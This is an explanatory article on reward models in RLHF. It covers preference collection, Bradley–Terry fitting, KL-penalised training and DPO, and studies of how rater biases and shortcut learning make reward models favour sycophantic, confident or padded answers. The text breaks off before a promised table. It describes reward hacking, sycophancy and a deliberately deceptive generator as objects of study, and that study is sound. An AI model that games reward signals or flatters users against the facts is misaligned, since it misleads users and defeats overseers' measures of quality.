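# Reward models as stand-ins for human judgement in the training of language models

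## From what people want to a number a model can be trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, higher for better answers. Language model developers use it in place of a human judge. They ask people to compare answers, train the network to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

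Reward models are needed because a new language model has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and it is impractical for people to mark every attempt a model makes during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted that systems that learn by trial and error need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch. They collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a reward function to them, and used that function to score the remaining attempts.

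They tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. The system learned most of the tasks from at most a few hours of this work, with people judging less than 1% of what it did. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to instructions in general and introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT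 to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), still describes the InstructGPT sequence as the standard pipeline.

### Collecting comparisons

In the first step, raters write example answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and developers fine-tune the language model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The *base policy* is this fine-tuned model before any training on a reward.

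Next the developers sample several answers to each prompt and ask raters to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gave them four to nine answers to rank at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone that have no single correct form. Some interfaces also let raters show how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes one early scale with eight grades, which the developers collapsed to a plain win or loss before training the reward model.

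Each comparison usually contributes one bit of information, which records which of two answers the rater preferred. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert notes. The bit also doesn't record why the rater preferred one. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which had the right name but was also longer and more careful in tone. Finding out which of these features led to the choice would require other comparisons in which they vary separately.

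### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is normally a language model too, with its last layer swapped for a small one that outputs a single number. Training it requires a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, to choices, which raters supply. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

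P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game.

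For each pair in the data, the training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the network gives both answers the same score, the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 if the network scores the chosen answer two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.127 if it scores it two points lower, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* derives this loss step by step by maximum likelihood, which means that the scores that minimise it are those that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

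The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its demonstrations.

A small example shows what the fit does with disagreement. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with the user to an answer that corrects the mistake. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer and forty per cent prefer the correction. Let Δ be the score of the agreeing answer minus the score of the correction. The average loss over all raters is

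−0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ),

and it reaches its minimum where σ(Δ) = 0.6, that is, where Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The agreeing answer ends up 0.405 points ahead. The forty per cent who preferred the correction have an effect on the size of the gap, which would have been ln 9, or 2.197, had the split been 90 to 10. But the sign goes to the majority. The facts of the matter appear nowhere in the calculation.

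The figure of 0.405 assumes that raters never answer at random and that they all share one set of preferences. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip even when one option is plainly better. A 60/40 split then implies that attentive choices divide about 61 to 39, and the gap grows to 0.452. Preferences may also differ between raters. A 60/40 split could come from raters who each lean slightly towards agreement, or from two camps that would never change their minds, and the basic model assigns 0.405 to both populations. Liu and colleagues regard this as an open statistical problem, part of which is deciding whether the score should estimate average taste, the taste of a subgroup, or something else.

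In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted raters' choices nearly as well as the raters predicted one another's, which was about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This is a good result, but agreement with raters doesn't show whether the raters were right.

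### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers can generate answers, score them, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The early projects on language models did this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small. They did not simply maximise the score, however. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

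maximise (average reward) − (1/τ) × K.

Here K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy to the trained one. It is the average, over answers written by the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the base policy. K is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. If the base policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, K is 0.368 nats.

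Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy varied, so that it does not collapse into producing one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the sort of text on which the reward model had its training. The second purpose matters more here, because a score for an answer unlike anything in the comparisons is an extrapolation. (The main InstructGPT models had a further term in the objective, which rewarded them for still predicting ordinary text, because the new training had lowered their results on some public benchmarks.)

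The number τ is the *optimisation pressure*. A large τ makes the penalty cheap and lets the reward dominate. For this objective the best possible policy has an exact form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the basis of their analysis:

trained probability of an answer = base probability × exp(τ × reward) / Z.

For each prompt, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula reweights the base policy's answers according to their scores. If two answers are equally likely under the base policy and their scores are one point apart, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at τ = 1, and 148 times as likely at τ = 5. An answer with probability zero under the base policy stays at zero, whatever its score. A real training run only approximates this ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues expect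 the approximation to hold when the network is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence.

*Best-of-n* sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A developer draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more optimization pressure. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the base policy, so K applies to them as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes it as ln n − (n − 1)/n. K therefore grows slowly with n. It is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers.

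Gao and colleagues report many of their results in terms of d, the square root of K, because K behaves like a squared distance. In their reinforcement-learning runs without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. They also warn against using K to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much larger K than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a policy can drift far in directions unrelated to the reward.

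A third method needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which equals 1/τ times the logarithm of the ratio of trained probability to base probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Developers can then fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without reinforcement learning. The policy now contains the reward model implicitly, and the 60/40 split affects the policy just as it affected the score.

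Papers use symbols inconsistently. The letter β in particular stands for the optimisation pressure in one paper and its inverse in another, so "raising β" can mean opposite things. The table converts the main usages to τ, K and d as defined above.

| Source | Symbol in the source | Meaning there | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | β | optimisation pressure | τ |
| Stiennon and colleagues | β | weight of the KL penalty | 1/τ |
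| Ouyang and colleagues | β | weight of the KL penalty | 1/τ |
| Ouyang and colleagues | K | number of answers a rater ranks | none |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | β | weight of the KL penalty | 1/τ |
| Liu and colleagues | τ | weight of the KL penalty | 1/τ |
| Liu and colleagues | β, in their discussion of raters | reliability of a rater | none |
| Gao and colleagues | β | constant in a fitted curve | none |

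### How far the signal lies from the goal

Put end to end, the steps form a chain:

the thing wanted → the rater's impression → the label → the reward model's score → the policy.

Something can go wrong at each step. The rater's impression may not match what the user wanted, because the rater is usually a stranger to the task. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and might misread what a user meant. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to avoid a worse problem from an earlier project on summaries, in which raters had given high marks to model outputs that the researchers considered fairly poor. They gave their raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. This is about as much as one could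 ask of raters, though the project took the researchers' own judgement as the standard of a good summary.

How raters turn their impressions into labels depends on what they are instructed to prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the InstructGPT training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, explaining that these were what they really cared about. The team knew that its training labels measured something other than its goal, and left the harder design decisions to later work. The reward model then adds its own error in predicting the labels. Finally, training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, including ones unlike any that raters compared, and with enough optimization the score can keep rising while true quality falls.

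Two terms help keep these problems apart, though neither is standard. *Directness* is how few steps lie between the training signal and what people want. *Fidelity* is how well the signal ranks answers by what people want, both before and after a model has trained against it. More direct signals often have higher fidelity, since every step is a chance for error, but a direct signal can still have low fidelity and an indirect one can have high fidelity.

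Reward models can match human judgements of summaries better than a simpler measure, despite the extra steps needed to build them. ROUGE, an old automatic measure, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference, without using raters' impressions, labels or a trained network. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from models they had trained with human feedback. Their reward models agreed with the raters 62% of the time on the latter. The larger reward model was also sensitive to content, scoring the original summary above a version with the participants' roles reversed 97% of the time.

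The opposite case, a direct signal that measures the wrong thing, arises when developers let users rate the answers. Many applications now show a thumbs-up button or offer two answers to choose from, so no stranger has to interpret what the user meant. These ratings are about as direct a signal of the user's satisfaction as one could get. But a user who holds a false belief is perhaps the worst person to judge whether an answer is correct, and may well reward one that agrees with him. Lambert lists as an open question in data collection whether the person who writes a prompt should be allowed to rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy, the habit of endorsing what users believe against the facts.

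For some tasks, developers can score a model's output with a program instead of human impressions, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for proofs. Training runs in 2026 use these program-checked rewards alongside learned ones, and many teams also use other models to make some of the comparisons that human raters used to make. Lambert describes the exact mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models as unknown. A program's check is only as good as its match with what someone wants. If a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a model can write a bad poem that still passes a perfect check of first letters.

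The two kinds of reward differ most in what a fault means. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a program-checked reward favours bad answers, someone has specified the check wrongly. A learned reward that favours agreement over correction may have no such fault, because it reflects what raters prefer, as intended. In the 60/40 example, more raters of the same kind and a larger network would only bring the learned gap closer to 0.405.

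## What human raters reward besides correctness

A label in the training data records an impression that a rater formed quickly. Annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to collect human judgements of quality, took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers 30 pence to score a pair of answers. They report a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out to less than a minute and a half per pair, too little time for most people to check a page of tax advice.

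A *social proxy* is a noticeable feature of an answer that wins people's approval without making the answer correct. Examples include agreement with the user, a confident manner, fluent prose, length and tidy formatting. These cues work fairly well among people, because a human writer usually needs some knowledge or effort to produce each one, but a language model can easily produce all of them whether or not the content is right.

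Raters sometimes choose an answer on even weaker grounds. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study, recorded where annotators looked as they compared answers. In one example, a user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator chose the other, which says that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, and looked most closely at its odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon.

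### Agreement

When two people reach the same view separately, the view is more likely to be right, and someone who agrees with an expert about their subject is probably worth asking about related questions. Agreement isn't evidence of this kind when the second person agrees only because the first has just stated an opinion. A language model is often in that position, since the user's opinion is in the prompt.

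The best-known measurement of raters' taste for agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. Each feature φ got the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B had more, and 0 if they were level. The team fitted the rule

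P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in scores. Each weight α measures how much a feature helps an answer win when everything else is equal. The fitted rule predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs ranked highest in the resulting chart, followed by an authoritative tone and empathy. Relevance and truthfulness came next, and conciseness was near the bottom. The effects were small, though, with a single feature changing an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% at most, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. The entry for beliefs combines agreement with what the user said and agreement with what the user implied, because the researchers could not reliably estimate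 the two separately. When they refitted the rule on parts of the data, or left out one feature at a time, agreement stayed near the top, but an authoritative tone sometimes overtook it.

Truthfulness also helped answers win. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers and labelled which was more truthful, and errors in those labels would tend to make truthfulness look less important than it was. The analysis also does not distinguish agreement with a true belief from agreement with a false one.

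A second experiment, described in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used only prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers sorted the 266 prompts into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. The easiest level includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that a tangent touches a curve at exactly one point. To get convincing sycophantic answers, the researchers instructed a model to deceive and used best-of-n sampling with n = 4,096 for each misconception.

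The reward model behind Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. But the bare corrections were single sentences such as "That seems wrong to me", which a well-written paragraph would probably outscore on any subject. A fairer test used corrections that explained the mistake. These usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but at the hardest level the sycophantic answer still outscored them 45% of the time.

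Crowdworkers, five to a pair, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, and did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and the researchers had denied them internet access. So when they chose the false answer, it was probably because it had convinced them, and enjoyment of being agreed with had little to do with it. The label comes out the same either way. (Whether training on approval makes models better at misleading raters is a further question, which this experiment does not address.)

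### Confidence and fluency

People who know a subject tend to hesitate less when they talk about it, and bluffing is risky because acquaintances remember who was wrong. Fluent writing suggests education and some care. The risk of bluffing is absent when a crowdworker rates a language model's answer, because the answer has no author whom the crowdworker might meet again or whose reputation could suffer.

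Hosking and colleagues first measured how much different faults lower an answer's rating. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs from one to five on overall quality, and another group marked each output for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting a source text. The researchers also included some answers to different questions. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though being paired with the wrong question doesn't make an answer less accurate. Their bad first impression of these answers seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

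In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, told to use Wikipedia or Google, looked for factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. Crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. The figures were 4.3% and 20.3% for answers written without any instruction about style, and 7.1% and 12.5% for the cautious ones. The crowdworkers thus ranked the three groups in the reverse order, reporting the most errors in the cautious answers. The researchers found the fewest there, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

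The authors' sample had 300 answers in five styles, or roughly 60 per style, so a four-point gap between styles amounts to two or three answers. The authors also knew what they were looking for. Still, neither problem could easily produce a tenfold gap between crowdworkers and authors on the same style of answer.

Complex language interfered less than confident language with crowdworkers' ability to spot errors. When the researchers had models write in simple or technical words, crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in both, 5.1% and 4.4%. The researchers' own check found somewhat fewer errors in the technical answers. Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with overall scores (0.68) than complexity did (0.53), but the correlation doesn't show whether sounding confident raised an answer's score or good answers seemed more confident.

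The HH-RLHF comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed date from 2022, and Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2. The 24.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of a current model's error rate. However, readers' habit of trusting a confident tone has probably changed less than the models have.

### Length and formatting

A long answer usually means that someone made an effort, and it is more likely to contain what the reader needs. Headings and lists suggest that someone has organized the material. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until answers became repetitive.

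The effect of length on ratings is hard to isolate because better answers are often longer. *JudgmentBench* used answers of deliberately different quality, and the better ones were mostly the longer ones. The researchers regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 of these comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the annotators' original advantage over chance in picking the better answer. If annotators had originally picked it 70% of the time, for example, length would account for about 13 of the 20 points above chance. *JudgmentBench* warns against calling all of this bias, since a thorough answer needs more words.

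The evidence on formatting is more indirect. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read two sets of comments on ableist language in a text, one by a person and one by an AI system. They agreed with both sets about equally when judging sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI system's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the person's. The study attributes this preference to style and structure, which is plausible, but a proper test would have shown participants the same comments in two different layouts.

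### Who is doing the rating

Paid annotators follow instructions to judge answers to other people's questions. They have little at stake, which partly protects them from flattery but also gives them little reason to check the answers closely. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who corrected labels suggested by an AI system, and found a weak tendency to leave errors unreported to save work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Instructions seem to matter more. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, people who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than scores from people who had only rated quality.

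Experts can check claims that a crowdworker has to take on trust, but they cost more and each covers only one field. It is much less clear how well they resist social proxies. Hosking and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, but they served as the "experts" themselves. They judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so their advantage was probably patience more than specialist knowledge. Experts also disagree with each other, as the researchers in the early summarisation project did.

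Users who rate their own conversations know what they wanted, but they may be rating an answer about themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points, averaged over three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate there is zero by construction, because the study used posts whose writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong. On descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

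They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had set up to affirm them or not. Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming source more, and in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they said they were 13% more likely to return to it. After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who had talked to the other model.

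This is good evidence about users' ratings. Users tend to rate an answer highly when it has just distorted their judgement, and a developer who trains on those ratings will reward the distortion. OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. The evidence has limits, which Cheng and colleagues largely acknowledge. The participants were all in the United States, and no group got a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from participants' dislike of disapproval.

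These results are weaker evidence about paid annotators. Each participant rated one kind of reply, while an annotator typically sees two and picks one, and the contrast might make empty praise easier to spot. An annotator is also not the person whose conduct is in question. However, participants who only imagined the conflict favoured affirmation at least as strongly as those who discussed a real one, and HH-RLHF crowdworkers did a similar kind of imagining when they chose replies as if they had written the request themselves.

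*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined which answers different raters had chosen. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In tests, the grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

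| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Crowdworkers tended to favour agreement mostly when the user had a point, which makes the finding by Sharma and colleagues on the same dataset somewhat less worrying. Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement most when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is broadly consistent with the *Science* experiments. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the raters alone.

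Raters' preferences don't explain all sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested models with three to eight billion parameters, from three open families, at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

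### Changes within one rater

The same person may also judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this *rater state shift*: a lasting change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control that comes from the conditions of the work, such as long exposure to distressing material. If r(A | s) is the score a rater in state s would give answer A, the reward model learns from the average

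P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

Suppose rested raters prefer a correction to an answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time, while exhausted raters prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time. If exhausted raters supply 40% of the labels, the agreeing answer wins 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 55% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.20 higher than the correction. With labels from rested raters alone, the model would have learned to score the correction 0.20 higher. More labels of the same kind would not fix this, and checking agreement between raters may not either, because people who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias.

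This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions, the effect sizes that would count as support, and a plan for a pilot study on public models, but they have no data of their own. They point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with less on people who compare chatbot answers. Datasets also rarely include how many hours raters had worked or what they had seen before.

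There is a little evidence that raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If these changes are random, they would largely average out over many labels. Showing rater state bias would require finding that the changes run in one direction and vary with working conditions.

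### Where approval is part of the goal

Some requests, such as one for a wedding speech joke, have no correct answer to check against, so a rater's approval is most of what can be measured. Even a factual answer fails if the user can't follow it, so clear structure and a suitable tone are often part of what the user wanted, and rewarding them is not always a distortion.

When raters reward warmth, it is hard to tell whether they are rewarding kindness or sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of sycophancy in personal advice, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. So these raters were rewarding kindness, at least in part. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test, objects that *ELEPHANT* counts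 warmth itself as a sign of sycophancy. Its researchers produced replies with as little warmth as possible. These passed *ELEPHANT*, but most failed the part of *FIGS* that tests for an appropriate amount of validation.

A reply can also be warm without agreeing with the user. In one of the *Science* experiments, the researchers varied a reply's verdict and tone separately, with the tone either friendly and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The verdict changed the quality ratings, but the tone had no significant effect. A model could in principle tell a user kindly that he is in the wrong, and comparisons between such answers would help a reward model learn to distinguish warmth from agreement. Existing datasets contain many cases in which the user is right and raters sensibly prefer the answer that says so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on these datasets may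 still learn a broader association between agreement and reward.

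## How reward models learn surface features in place of quality

A broad association of this kind is a *shortcut*, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned to use the shapes' locations instead of their outlines.

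The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

In a reward model, a shortcut is a surface feature that predicts which answers raters chose in the training data but does not predict quality elsewhere. Many shortcuts come from raters' tastes, but a reward model can learn them even from raters who never make mistakes.

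### Why the pairwise loss invites shortcuts

Suppose raters always choose the better of two answers, and the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. Take a reward model that can only measure length, and let w be the lead it gives to the longer answer. Its average loss is

−0.7 ln σ(w) − 0.3 ln σ(−w).

At w = 0 the loss is 0.693 and its slope is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so training increases w. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 at w = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The calculation uses only how often length and quality go together. The result would be the same whether length made answers better, good writers happened to write more, or the association were an accident of data collection. Any feature more common in winners than in losers lowers the loss in this way, unless the network already gets the same information from something else.

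A network that recognised quality perfectly would gain nothing from using length, but real networks can't do that. Suppose the network also has a signal of quality that is right in 80% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The loss is then lowest when the network gives 1.386 points to the answer that looks better and 0.847 points to the longer one. Adding length reduces the loss from 0.500 to 0.447 but changes no rankings, because the quality signal outweighs length whenever the two conflict. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore 80% with or without the length term, and a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice it.

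Two other properties of training also lead networks to learn surface features, according to Geirhos and colleagues. This loss is a form of cross-entropy, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training algorithms favour simple functions. Counting words is a much simpler function than checking a proof. More data rarely helps, because a larger dataset from the same source usually contains the same regularities.

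### Why a shortcut passes the test and fails in use

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held out from the original dataset. The same kinds of models wrote the test answers and the training answers, so the longer answer is better in about 70% of the test pairs too. Training a policy weakens this link between length and quality. At τ = 5, the formula for the ideal policy makes a longer but no better answer about 69 times as likely as its shorter rival. Long answers in the original data were often long because they contained more information, but the policy writes long answers because length raises the score.

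Suppose the longer answer in each training pair was exactly 100 words longer, and the reward model extrapolates linearly, adding 0.847 points per 100 words. The policy learns to pad its answers, and pairs of its answers now differ by 200 words for reasons unrelated to quality. Length then contributes 1.694 points to each comparison, more than the 1.386 points for quality, so the reward model always scores the longer answer higher. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, although its weights haven't changed.

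The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which, for answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, superficial features that correlate with quality mostly determine the score.

A reward model's accuracy can drop even before the policy has trained on it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model only on ready-made answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. It correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. A second reward model, trained only on the policy's own answers, scored 63.0% on the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% on the policy's pairs. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would therefore have chosen the model that was less accurate on the policy's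 answers. The experiment doesn't identify which features caused the drop, so it is evidence about the effect of changing the data more than about any particular shortcut.

### Length as the standard example

Researchers have studied length more than any other shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early investigation of how length correlates with reward in RLHF. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues tested reward models on 16,038 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, and included a baseline that scores answers only by their length. The baseline agreed with the users 59.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the best trained reward model and 59.3% for a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

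On questions with checkable answers, the length baseline picked the correct answer over an incorrect one only 46% of the time, and 31% of the time on programming problems. Length therefore predicted people's choices moderately well but was slightly worse than chance at identifying correct answers.

Frick and colleagues also report results for the pairs in which users chose the shorter answer. Three of the trained reward models ranked fewer than 40% of these pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. The accuracy of the best reward model overall fell from 66.6% to 55.8%. Some drop is expected even if a model doesn't use length as a shortcut, because these users went against the usual pattern of choosing the longer answer, but accuracy below 50% is harder to explain this way.

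Longer responses sometimes score higher because they contain more information, and raters sometimes prefer them for the same reason. A fair test of length bias therefore has to vary length while holding quality fixed.

### Biases in recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such a test on five public reward models. Four of them, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from AllenAI, are recent and score well on public benchmarks. Skywork-Llama-8B topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth is an older model based on the DeBERTa network. None has more than about eight billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the larger private reward models that AI companies use.

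To test for length bias, the researchers used school maths problems, because one can lengthen a solution without changing its answer. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then wrote a more verbose version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the original and verbose versions above the wrong solution equally often.

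The researchers also tried to remove the bias. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, its internal state, from which the last layer computes the score. They averaged the states for verbose correct solutions, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference. This gives a direction p, scaled to length one, that separates verbose from concise. They call it a *probe*. They then replaced each state h with

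h − (p · h) p,

which deletes the part of h that lies along p, and computed the score from what remained. The method requires no retraining, and they built probes for the other biases in the same way.

The table gives the main results. The length columns show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The hedging column shows the average drop in its accuracy, in percentage points, across four sets of questions when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The last column shows how often it favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

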